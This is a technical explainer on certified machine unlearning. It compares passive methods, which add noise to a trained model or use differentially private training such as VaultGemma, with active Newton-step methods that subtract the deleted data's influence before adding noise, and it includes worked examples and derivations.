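# Passive and Active Certified Unlearning: Adding Noise to a Trained Model or Subtracting the Deleted Data's Influence First

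## What certified unlearning promises and how the two families differ

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Certified unlearning comes with a proof that two numbers, ε and δ, bound how well anyone could tell the changed model from one trained without the deleted data. Most certified methods rely on random noise in the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training. Passive methods add enough noise to the trained model to mask the deleted data's entire effect. Active methods first move the model toward the one that retraining without that data would have produced, so the noise only has to mask the remaining difference.

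Much of the demand for deletion comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, cite a similar law in California and a proposed one in Canada. These laws leave some doubt about whether erasing the records is enough or whether models trained on them must change too. The US Federal Trade Commission took the stricter view in January 2021, when it ordered the maker of a photo storage app to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived from that data. Developers also have their own reasons to remove data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, mention poisoned examples, which an attacker plants to corrupt a model, and copyrighted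 or otherwise impermissible material collected unintentionally for training.

Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on models already trained on it, and Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, warn that an attacker may be able to extract information about the record from those models. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data is sure to remove that influence, and researchers judge every other method against it. But Sekhari and colleagues estimate that retraining a modern model takes weeks of computing and resources worth millions for each deletion request. Retraining also requires the developer to keep the whole training set indefinitely, and Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, observe that this leaves the data open to attacks and breaches. A developer could instead store spare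 models in advance, each trained without certain points, but the number of spares grows with the size of the dataset.

A method that takes less computation still needs some way of showing that it worked, and good scores on the usual forgetting tests are weak evidence. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst (2026) tested unlearning methods that mostly scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard test. Hostile prompts still recovered the targeted facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. A certificate, by contrast, is a theorem about every possible test of the released model, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

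### What the certificate guarantees

S is the training set of n points, U is the forget set of at most m points to delete, and R is the retain set, the rest of S. A learning algorithm A trains a model A(S) on S. An unlearning algorithm Ā takes the forget set, the trained model and side information T(S), and produces a new model. Side information is whatever the developer has stored besides the model for use at deletion time, from a few summary statistics to the whole dataset.

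The guarantee has to concern the probabilities of the new model's parameters, because parameters that are merely close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted point was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example using a linear regression in which training point i has a 1 in coordinate i, zeros everywhere else, and the label i. If training starts from zero or penalises large weights, the weight on coordinate i is non-zero when point i was in the data and exactly zero when it was not. An unlearner that shrinks this weight to 0.001 comes very close to retraining, but anyone who reads the weight can still tell that the point was there. Adding noise removes this clue by making a weight of 0.001 about as likely without the point as with it.

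Sekhari and colleagues supplied the definition that much later work has adopted. A pair (A, Ā) is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset S of size n, every forget set U of at most m points and every set W of possible models,

Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(R), T(R)) ∈ W] + δ,

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The left side describes what actually happens: the developer trains on everything and then deletes U. The right side is a reference run, a hypothetical history in which the developer trains on R alone and then calls the unlearner with an empty request, ∅. The set W stands for any event an observer could check, such as "the weight on coordinate 7 exceeds 0.001".

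With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65. The definition then requires that any outcome be at most 1.65 times as likely after unlearning as in the reference run, plus δ, and that the same bound hold with the two swapped. Suppose an attacker's test for whether a model learned from a particular patient's record wrongly flags 10% of reference-run models, which never had the record. After unlearning, the test can flag at most 16.5% of models, plus δ, and at least about 6%, so a flag is poor evidence that the model ever learned from the record.

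The allowance δ covers rare outcomes in which the ratio bound fails, and a developer would typically want a value such as 0.00001. At ε = δ = 0 the two runs have identical distributions, which retraining achieves trivially. The guarantee weakens as ε grows. Sekhari and colleagues assume ε ≤ 1 throughout, but Huang and Canonne note that deployed privacy systems commonly use values well above 1. At ε = 5 the factor is already 148, so a test that flags one reference model in 200 could flag about three in four unlearned models without breaking the guarantee. The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithms' randomness, and the bound must hold for the worst-case dataset and forget set.

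### Two choices of reference run

Guo and colleagues define certified removal by comparing the unlearned model directly with A(R), the output of plain retraining, without the extra call to the unlearner. This is perhaps the more natural choice, but it causes problems when training is deterministic, as it is whenever an algorithm simply finds the parameters with the lowest loss.

A deterministic algorithm trained on R returns one particular model with probability 1. Any other outcome has probability 0 in the reference run, so it may have probability at most δ after unlearning. The unlearner must therefore return exactly the retrained model with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding Gaussian noise does not help, because a continuous distribution returns any given point with probability 0. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*,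 accordingly treat randomness in the learning algorithm as a general requirement of the plain-retraining comparison. Guo and colleagues supply this randomness by adding a random linear term to the training loss, so each training run produces a slightly different model. Every model is then perturbed from the start, even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

With the empty-request reference, the unlearner adds noise in both histories, so the definition compares two distributions of possible models even when training is deterministic. A developer can therefore publish the exact, noise-free model and lose accuracy only when a deletion request arrives, which is the main practical reason to prefer Sekhari and colleagues' version. Their version is also more general, because the unlearner can respond to an empty request by adding whatever noise a randomised learner would have added.

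An unlearner that discards the trained model and always returns the same useless one satisfies the empty-request version of the definition perfectly, with ε = δ = 0, because its output is the same in both runs. The certificate therefore doesn't measure accuracy, and any comparison of methods has to measure it separately. Sekhari and colleagues do this with deletion capacity, the largest number of points a method can unlearn before its expected error on new data exceeds the best achievable by more than a set amount.

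Other variants change the comparison in smaller ways. Neel and colleagues put both the unlearned and the retrained model through the same publishing step, which adds noise, and require the published models to be hard to tell apart. An algorithm may therefore keep a noiseless internal copy that would fail the test. They call unlearning "perfect" only if the stored state passes too, which matters if someone might break into the developer's systems. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, keep the empty-request reference but measure the gap by Rényi divergence, a single number for how far apart two distributions are, with a parameter that controls how heavily large probability ratios count. Benarroch and colleagues also keep the empty-request reference, but certify only one specified request on one specified dataset, which permits less noise for points that are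 easy to forget.

### How much noise hides a difference

The inequalities come from differential privacy (DP), which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the same two-way bound holds between its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one record. DP protects every record, including the ones that stay, whereas unlearning has to hide only the deleted records, with the same R on both sides of the comparison. A differentially private model therefore satisfies the unlearning guarantee for any single record without further work, but DP is stronger than unlearning requires. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored one. It is not differentially private, yet deleting a stored case removes that case's influence completely.

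Both kinds of guarantee use the same recipe for noise. It starts from sensitivity, the largest change in an output when up to m data points are added or removed. For a function f from datasets to parameter vectors, the global sensitivity is the maximum of ‖f(S) − f(S′)‖ over all pairs of datasets that differ in at most m points, where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The word "global" means that the maximum runs over every possible dataset, however unlike the real one. The Gaussian mechanism then adds to each parameter an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation

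σ = (sensitivity / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε up to 1 this is enough for the (ε, δ) bound between any two outputs no further apart than the sensitivity.

In the case of one parameter, the two distributions can be drawn as bell curves of equal width, one centred on the value from the actual history and the other on the value from the reference run. An observer sees a single draw and has to guess which curve it came from. The curves have the same height midway between the centres, so a draw there doesn't help the observer guess. Further out, the nearer curve is higher, and the ratio of the heights grows without limit toward the tails. No finite ε can bound this ratio everywhere, so δ has to account for the tails, where the bound fails. Widening both curves makes them overlap more and moves the region where the ratio is large further out, where draws rarely land.

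At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ ≈ 9.7 times the sensitivity, so the centres are only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Halving ε doubles the noise, but making δ 100,000 times smaller raises it by only about 40%, because δ enters through the square root of a logarithm. The total displacement also grows with the number of parameters, d. Sensitivity measures the shift of the whole parameter vector, but the noise goes into each parameter separately, and a vector of d independent draws has a length of about σ√d. With a million parameters, the total displacement is about a thousand times σ.

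Every term in the formula except the sensitivity is chosen to set the strength of the guarantee, so the only way to add less noise for a given guarantee is to reduce the sensitivity.

### The loss function and its constants

Bounding a sensitivity takes some knowledge of how training responds to data. Most of the theory concerns empirical risk minimisation, which covers methods such as linear and logistic regression. A loss function f(w, z) scores how badly the model with parameters w does on data point z, and training looks for the w with the lowest average loss over the training set. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and the gradient of the average loss is zero at an interior minimum. The Hessian is the d × d table of second derivatives, and it describes how the loss curves in each direction. Four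 constants bound the behaviour of these quantities:

| Constant | Name | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Lipschitz constant of the loss | Moving from w to w′ changes the loss on any point by at most L‖w − w′‖ | No single data point can pull on the parameters with a force greater than L |
| λ | Strong convexity | The loss curves upward by at least λ in every direction | The loss is a bowl with one lowest point; a larger λ means a steeper-sided bowl |
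| β | Smoothness | Moving from w to w′ changes the gradient by at most β‖w − w′‖ | The bowl is nowhere more sharply curved than β |
| M | Lipschitz constant of the Hessian | Moving from w to w′ changes the Hessian by at most M‖w − w′‖ | The curvature itself changes slowly; M is zero for a perfectly quadratic bowl |

L and λ together limit how far a deletion can move the minimum. Deleting a data point removes its pull, which L caps, and the minimum shifts until the bowl's slope balances the missing pull. The shift is small in a steep bowl but can be large in a shallow one. β and M matter for active methods. β helps determine how quickly gradient steps approach the new minimum, and M helps determine how far a prediction based on the curvature at the old minimum can miss it.

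A developer can guarantee a positive λ for a convex loss by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², which discourages large parameters. The loss surface of an ordinary neural network has many dips, so no such λ exists and guarantees that depend on λ do not directly apply.

### The formal split between passive and active

Hu and colleagues describe most unlearning as two operations in sequence: a deterministic adjustment that brings the model near the retrained one, then noise to obscure the remaining error. They used the names "passive" and "active" in 2025 for models that learn from a stream of data, with an adjustment that does nothing in the passive case. Heinzler and colleagues turned this into a general definition. In their class of methods, training is deterministic and the unlearner has the form

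Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) = Ā₀(U, A(S), T(S)) + ν,

where Ā₀ is a deterministic update and ν is fresh random noise, usually Gaussian. The method is passive if Ā₀ returns A(S), the trained model unchanged. By the letter of the definition every method of this form is active, and passive methods are the special case with an idle update. In ordinary use, theirs included, "active" refers to methods whose update does approximate retraining.

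Both families offer the same certificate and use the same formula for σ, but they differ in the distance that goes into the formula. A passive method must hide the full influence of the forget set, ‖A(S) − A(R)‖, in the worst case over the deletions that the certificate covers. An active method must hide only the residual, which is the distance between the updated model and the retrained one. Achieving this smaller distance requires computation at deletion time and any side information the update uses, such as a stored Hessian or the retained data.

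The trade-off is easiest to see when the "model" is the mean of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with up to ten deletions allowed. Removing ten numbers moves the mean by at most 0.001, so at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 a passive method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0097. That is roughly twice the largest standard error such a mean can have from sampling. If the limit rises to 100 deletions, the noise rises to 0.097 and the published mean is of little use. An active method needs only the old mean, the count and the numbers to be deleted. It subtracts those numbers from the total and divides by the new count. This reproduces the retrained mean exactly, so it needs no noise, and Sekhari and colleagues use it as an example of unlearning with ε = δ = 0.

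Subtraction is exact here because an average minimizes squared loss, which is quadratic. For most other losses, a point's influence depends on the other points in a more complicated way, and an active method can only estimate it. One way is to take a Newton step, which uses the gradient and Hessian at the old minimum to estimate the new one. The active method's advantage over a passive one then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

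Some well-known methods do not fit the additive form. Guo and colleagues put noise into the training loss, and Benarroch and colleagues add some at every gradient step of unlearning. Both methods still move the model toward the retrained one, so they belong with the active methods in any practical comparison. Heinzler and colleagues do not regard the restriction to deterministic training and additive noise as essential to their results.

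Papers use these terms differently. In *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023), which covers models that many separate participants train together, "active" means that the participant whose data must be deleted takes part in the unlearning. "Lazy" is more likely to cause confusion, because Heinzler and colleagues use it as a synonym for "passive", while Huang and Canonne had already defined it differently. Huang and Canonne call an unlearner lazy if it changes nothing when the deletion request is empty: Ā(∅, A(S), T(S)) = A(S). This condition doesn't limit what the unlearner does with a real request, so a lazy unlearner may be active. A passive unlearner that adds noise on every call is not lazy in this sense, because it also adds noise when the request is empty. If an unlearner is lazy in this sense, sending the retrained model through it with an empty request returns the same model, so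 the two disputed reference runs, Guo and colleagues' and Sekhari and colleagues', give the same comparison.

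## Passive unlearning: noise added to the trained model

The standard passive method, output perturbation, comes from research on private training. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, describe a version for models trained with a penalty on large parameters, such as regularised logistic regression. Applied to unlearning, the method has four steps:

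1. Train on the full set S until the average loss reaches its minimum, at parameters w_S.
2. Choose m, the largest number of deletions to cover, and bound how far removing m points could move that minimum, whatever the dataset.
3. Use this distance as the sensitivity in the Gaussian formula, which gives σ.
4. Add an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to each parameter and release the result.

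The second step is the only one that needs a proof.

### How far m deletions can move the minimum

Write F_S for the average loss over the n training points and w_R for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the retain set. At w_R the gradients of the retained points sum to zero, so only the deleted points contribute to the gradient of F_S there:

∇F_S(w_R) = (1/n) · Σ_{z∈U} ∇f(w_R, z).

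Each gradient in the sum has norm at most L, and the sum has at most m terms, so the gradient of F_S at w_R has norm at most mL/n.

Strong convexity converts this slope into a distance. If a bowl curves upward by at least λ in every direction, then at distance D from its lowest point the slope is at least λD. The lowest point of F_S is w_S, so λ‖w_S − w_R‖ can be no larger than mL/n. Dividing by λ gives the stability bound

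‖w_S − w_R‖ ≤ mL/(nλ).

Heinzler and colleagues prove the bound using inequalities instead of zero gradients, so their version also holds when the parameters must stay within a fixed region and the minimum lies on its edge.

In the earlier example of the mean of 10,000 numbers, the loss is ½(w − z)² and L and λ both equal 1, so the bound is again 0.001 for ten deletions. The mean moves that far if the ten deleted numbers are all 1 and the rest are all 0, so no smaller bound in terms of these constants could hold for every dataset.

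Two details can raise the sensitivity in practice. First, L must bound the gradient of the penalty as well as that of the data loss. The penalty's gradient grows with the parameters, so the developer must cap their length. For logistic regression with data vectors no longer than B and parameters no longer than R_w, Heinzler and colleagues use L = B + λR_w. Second, training stops slightly short of the minimum. If it always ends within a distance τ of the minimum, the sensitivity rises by 2τ, because the actual model and the retrained one could each be off by τ.

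The bound grows without limit as λ approaches zero. With 100,000 training points, ten deletions and L = 1, the bound is 0.001 at λ = 0.1 and 1 at λ = 0.0001. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each parameter then rises from about 0.0097 to 9.7, which would overwhelm the learned values in most models.

This is a real effect and not just a weakness of the proof. An example is logistic regression with no penalty and a single feature that separates two classes perfectly except for one mislabelled point. That point keeps the best weight finite. Without it, a larger weight always lowers the loss, so the best weight is infinite and no finite amount of noise can hide the deletion.

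A developer can increase λ, but a heavier penalty moves the model away from the best fit to the data. Heinzler and colleagues point out that tuning for accuracy often selects a small λ, when the noise is largest. Many real datasets add curvature of their own, but a bound that must hold for all possible datasets cannot depend on it.

### Noise at training time or noise on request

A developer can add the noise before releasing the model or wait until someone asks for a deletion. Both options use the same amount of noise but protect different people.

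Adding noise at training time makes the released model differentially private (DP), and the unlearner returns it unchanged. Huang and Canonne prove in a few lines that this counts as unlearning. Suppose the DP bound holds for any two datasets that differ in up to m records, as S and R do. The output is A(S) after a real request and A(R) in the reference run, so the DP bound is already the inequality that unlearning requires.

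When someone requests deletion, the developer erases the record from storage and leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker has no second model to compare with the first. The noise also protects everyone in the training set from the day of release, including people who never request deletion, but it makes the model less accurate for every user from the start. Huang and Canonne describe unlearning as an added benefit, with no further loss of accuracy, for an organisation that has already accepted a less accurate model for the sake of privacy.

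Noise can also be added before the end of training. Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the loss, as Guo and colleagues do. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the usual method for neural networks, adds noise at every gradient step. DP-SGD never produces an exact model, whereas output perturbation produces one that the developer has to destroy.

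Adding noise only on request keeps the model's full accuracy until the first deletion, but the certificate covers only the model released after the request. Anyone who downloaded the earlier model still has w_S, with the deleted person's full influence in it. They learn nothing further from the noisy release, since it is w_S plus random noise, but the release cannot undo the first disclosure. Noise on request therefore makes most sense when the model has stayed private, or when the concern is the developer's future use of the data rather than what outsiders may already have learned.

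After adding the noise, the developer can process the model further without weakening the guarantee. Huang and Canonne prove this for unlearners that use no side information. If f is any function of the model, random or not, applying f to the unlearner's output preserves the same ε and δ, because any event involving f(w) is also an event involving w, which the definition already covers. A developer can therefore round the parameters, compress the model or fine-tune it on unrelated data. An attacker's calculations on the model are also functions of this kind, so they cannot weaken the certificate either. The result requires f to use only the model, because a repair step that also used the forget set could restore the deleted data's influence.

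### From one record to many

DP guarantees usually cover a single record, while a deletion request may cover many. Group privacy extends the single-record guarantee to m records. Under pure DP, where δ = 0, removing one record changes the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing m records one at a time changes it by a factor of at most e^(mε). Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) state in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* that a model needs (ε/m)-DP for each record to provide ε-unlearning for m records.

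When δ is not zero, the same argument also gives a larger δ, because later factors of e^ε multiply the δ from earlier removals. After m removals, the total is δ · (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which grows exponentially with m.

For Gaussian noise this is needlessly pessimistic. Removing m records moves the centre of the bell curve at most m times as far as removing one, and the overlap between two bell curves can be calculated directly. Huang and Canonne use zero-concentrated differential privacy, which summarises the guarantee in one number, ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is the squared sensitivity divided by 2σ², so it becomes m²ρ for a group of m records. The formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) converts the result back to the usual ε and δ, for whatever δ the developer chooses.

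The table starts from noise of 9.7 times the one-record sensitivity, which gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 for a single deletion.

| Records deleted | One-at-a-time argument | Gaussian accounting, with δ kept at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 | ε = 0.5 |
| 5 | ε = 2.5, δ = 0.00017 | ε = 2.6 |
| 10 | ε = 5, δ = 0.0023 | ε = 5.5 |
| 20 | ε = 10, δ = 0.34 | ε = 12 |

At twenty records, the ratio bound can fail with a probability of about a third under the one-at-a-time argument, while the Gaussian accounting leaves δ unchanged. But ε = 12 corresponds to a factor of more than 160,000, so neither calculation gives a useful certificate. Keeping ε at 0.5 for twenty records requires twenty times as much noise.

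Pure DP also requires noise proportional to m, but the noise grows faster with the size of the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues use noise whose density falls exponentially with its length and whose average length is proportional to d, the number of parameters. The average length of Gaussian noise grows only with √d. At ε = 0.5 and a million parameters, the average length is about 2 million times the sensitivity for the pure DP noise and about 9,700 times for Gaussian noise. This difference is the main practical reason to accept a small δ.

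### What private training costs in accuracy

An ordinary neural network has no positive λ, so the stability bound doesn't apply. DP-SGD limits each example's influence directly. At every step it computes a separate gradient for each training example and shortens any that exceeds a fixed cap, so no example can shift the sum of the gradients by more than the cap. It then adds Gaussian noise to that sum, in proportion to the cap. An accounting method totals the privacy loss over all the steps.

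The best-known language model trained this way is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. It has one billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. The VaultGemma Team (2025) reports in *VaultGemma* that training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), and the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the cap. Large batches help because the noise is added only once to the combined gradient of all the sequences in a batch. For the same reason, two of the model's developers, Sinha and McKenna (2025), recommend using a much smaller model and much larger batches for private training than for ordinary training in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*.

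The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. The technical report compares the model's scores with those of two models trained without DP:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
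| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. GPT-2, from 2019, still beats VaultGemma on HellaSwag. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 can't be attributed to differential privacy alone, because Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma was built with the data and recipe of the older Gemma 2.

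Recall of facts worsens most in this table. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They then had it write articles on the same topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

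| Training | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, fine-tuning without DP gained nearly five percentage points. With ε = 16 the gain was about one point, although the difference from non-private fine-tuning was not statistically significant. With ε = 8 there was no gain. Both guarantees are weak, since even at ε = 8 the probability ratio can reach almost 3,000. Ramesh and colleagues also found that privately trained models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while getting more facts wrong. Evaluations that report only perplexity may therefore understate how much private training degrades the model.

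VaultGemma still seems to be the main example of a language model pretrained with DP. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) compared it with three ordinary models. Other work applies DP only to fine-tuning, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does for a code-completion model. This takes less compute, but the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't remove the influence of a person's records in the original training data.

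### Protecting a sequence is not protecting a person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a person's details appear in exactly one sequence, the model already meets the unlearning definition for that person with ε = 2, so a deletion request requires no change to the model. A test that wrongly flags 1% of models trained without the sequence can flag at most about 7.4% of models trained with it.

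Most people's data spans more than one sequence. The developers split long documents across several sequences and could sample the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a short page that appears seven times, the one-at-a-time argument gives ε = 14, a factor of about 1.2 million, and a person with dozens of pages online has no meaningful certificate.

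Group privacy gives only an upper limit on leakage, and the actual amount could be far smaller. The VaultGemma Team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text, checked whether it produced the next 50, and detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on text that appears at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of these passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without DP on similar data. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check how often each passage occurred in Google's own data. Still, the two results are compatible, because the guarantee is strong for text that appears once and weakens with every copy.

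Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can generally supply a fact that many training sequences contain, and that user-level protection would be better wherever developers can tell whose data is whose. User-level DP treats everything from one person as a single record, which is much closer to what someone requesting deletion means. But it requires more noise, or a limit on how much each person can contribute. For text collected from the web, the developer often cannot tell which passages concern the same person.

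### Running costs

At deletion time, passive unlearning requires no computation if the developer added noise at training time, and only d random draws if the developer adds noise on request. Neither version needs a stored Hessian or the retained data, so the developer could even destroy the whole dataset after training, which would remove the risk of a breach. Huang and Canonne stress that DP alone does not protect against a breach, because it limits only what the model reveals, and a thief could still copy the data from a server.

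The developer must choose m in advance and count the deletions. Once they exceed m, the certificate no longer holds at the stated ε. The usual remedy is to retrain, which is impossible if the data are gone. A cautious developer will therefore choose a large m, but covering 100 deletions takes 100 times as much noise as covering one, even if only one person ever requests deletion.

The noise must also be large enough for the worst possible dataset and deletion request. Regehr and colleagues observe that a DP algorithm must hide every possible deletion before the request is known, so knowing the forget set's contents doesn't help. Training on more data reduces the noise needed, because the stability bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Better processing of the trained model helps much less. Huang and Canonne prove that, for some convex losses, an unlearner without side information can delete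 at most a constant factor more points than DP training allows at the same accuracy.

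## Active unlearning by estimating influence with a Newton step

Once a deletion request arrives, the developer knows which points to delete and can estimate how far and in which direction those points moved the parameters. The standard estimate is a single Newton step.

### Estimating the retrained model

F_R is the average loss over the n − m retained points. Its gradient is zero at the retrained parameters w_R, which the developer wants but has not computed. The developer can compute the gradient and Hessian of F_R at the trained parameters w_S, and a Newton step uses them to estimate where the gradient is zero.

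1. Treat the gradient as if it changed at a constant rate between the two points. This gives ∇F_R(w_R) ≈ ∇F_R(w_S) + H·(w_R − w_S), where H is the Hessian of F_R at w_S.
2. Set the left side to zero and solve: w_R ≈ w_S − H⁻¹·∇F_R(w_S).
3. At w_S the gradients of all n training points sum to zero, so the retained points' gradients sum to minus those of the deleted points. Therefore ∇F_R(w_S) = −(1/(n − m)) · Σ_{z∈U} ∇f(w_S, z).
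4. Substitute this into step 2 to get the updated parameters:

w̄ = w_S + (1/(n − m)) · H⁻¹ · Σ_{z∈U} ∇f(w_S, z).

Heinzler and colleagues write the factor as 1/n because their n is the number of retained points. If the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, deleting a point also removes its share of the penalty.

The sign is positive because training moves parameters against the gradient. Each deleted point pulled the parameters in the direction that lowered its own loss, and adding its gradient reverses that pull. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. This change is small where the loss curves steeply, because the retained points hold the parameters in place, and much larger where the loss is nearly flat. Statisticians call this correction the influence function, and Guo and colleagues trace it to a 1982 book on regression by Cook and Weisberg.

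For the mean of a list of numbers, the formula reduces to the exact subtraction described earlier. It is only approximate for logistic regression, whose loss is not quadratic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people answered yes to a question, and the model has a single parameter w, the log-odds of a yes. Fitted without a penalty, w is ln(100/900) = −2.197. At that value, each yes has a gradient of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and every answer contributes a curvature of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If ten people who said yes ask for deletion, the formula changes w by −9/(990 × 0.09) = −0.101. Retraining would change it by −0.105, to ln(90/900).

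| Yes answers to delete | Distance to the retrained model | Length of the Newton step | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01005 | 0.01001 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.1054 | 0.1010 | 0.0044 |
| 20 | 0.2231 | 0.2041 | 0.0191 |

The first column of distances shows how much a passive method's noise has to mask, and the last shows the residual that an active method's noise has to mask. Deleting ten people's data instead of one person's makes the distance about ten times as large and the residual about a hundred times as large.

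### How far the estimate can miss

The only approximation is in step 1, where the derivation treats the curvature as constant. The Hessian's Lipschitz constant M limits how wrong that can be. Write D for the distance ‖w_R − w_S‖. At a fraction t of the way from w_S to w_R, the Hessian differs from H by at most M·t·D. Averaged over the whole path, t is one half, so the error in the predicted gradient is at most

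‖∇F_R(w_R) − ∇F_R(w_S) − H·(w_R − w_S)‖ ≤ (M/2)·D².

The first term on the left is zero. The second is −H·(w̄ − w_S), by the definition of w̄. What remains on the left is the length of H·(w̄ − w_R), so

‖H·(w̄ − w_R)‖ ≤ (M/2)·D².

The loss curves upward by at least λ in every direction, so multiplying a vector by H makes it at least λ times as long. Dividing by λ gives ‖w̄ − w_R‖ ≤ (M/(2λ))·D². The stability bound from passive unlearning says that D is at most mL/(nλ), and substituting it gives the bound on the residual:

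‖w̄ − w_R‖ ≤ m²L²M/(2n²λ³).

Sekhari and colleagues have a 2 in place of the ½ because they square a stability bound that is twice as large. Their version requires four times as much noise, but the amount depends on n, m and λ in the same way.

This bound is smaller than the passive distance mL/(nλ) by a factor of 2nλ²/(mLM). In the earlier example with 100,000 training points, ten deletions, L = 1 and λ = 0.1, the passive distance was 0.001. With M = ¼, the value Guo and colleagues use for logistic regression on data vectors no longer than 1, the residual is at most 0.00000125, or 800 times smaller.

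Because λ is cubed in the denominator, the bound on the Newton residual exceeds the bound on the passive distance when λ is small. In this example, that happens below about λ = 0.0035. At λ = 0.0001, the passive distance is at most 1, but the bound on the Newton residual is 1,250. The actual residual may well be tiny, as it is in the table above, where there is no penalty. But the noise has to cover the proven bound, so a developer who relies on worst-case constants gains from a Newton step only if the loss is curved enough.

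### Ridge regression and unfinished training

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on large parameters. The Hessian of this objective depends on the data vectors and the penalty but not on the current parameters, so M = 0 and the residual is zero. One Newton step therefore gives exactly the retrained model, whatever the size of the forget set, so Guo and colleagues certify it with ε = 0 and no noise.

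This exactness depends on w_S being the true minimum, because the derivation assumes in step 3 that the training gradients sum to zero there. If training stopped early, the average gradient at w_S is a nonzero vector g. The formula leaves g out, which adds an error of about H⁻¹g, whose norm can be as large as ‖g‖/λ. Even ridge regression then has a residual that must be hidden. In the log-odds example with ten deletions, stopping 0.01 short of the minimum raises the error from 0.004 to 0.015.

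Sekhari and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if training reaches a precision of order 1/n², the same order as the residual. For convex losses, standard optimisers can reach this precision in reasonable time. A developer who still has the retained data can also compute ∇F_R(w_S) directly and use the formula in step 2, which corrects the error left over from training along with the deletion. This requires reading every retained point again.

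The formula also requires a loss with second derivatives everywhere. Developers often penalize the absolute size of parameters to set many of them to exactly zero, but these penalties have a kink at zero, where no Hessian exists. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) extends approximate removal to such penalties, provided the Hessian of the loss itself is bounded.

### Adding the noise after the step

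Sekhari and colleagues follow the plain recipe of moving the model and then adding noise. At training time, the developer finds w_S, computes the Hessian of the average loss over all n points, and stores both. The training data can then go. When a request arrives with the points to delete, the unlearner

1. computes the deleted points' Hessians at w_S and subtracts them from the stored total, which leaves H for the retain set;
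2. sums the deleted points' gradients at w_S and takes the Newton step;
3. adds Gaussian noise to each parameter, with the residual bound as the sensitivity in the usual formula.

In the reference run the request is empty, so the sum of gradients is zero, the model stays at w_R, and the unlearner adds the same amount of noise. The two noise distributions are centred at w̄ and w_R, which are no further apart than the residual bound. The noise has to depend on the largest permitted m, not on the number of points in the request, because otherwise the empty request would get no noise.

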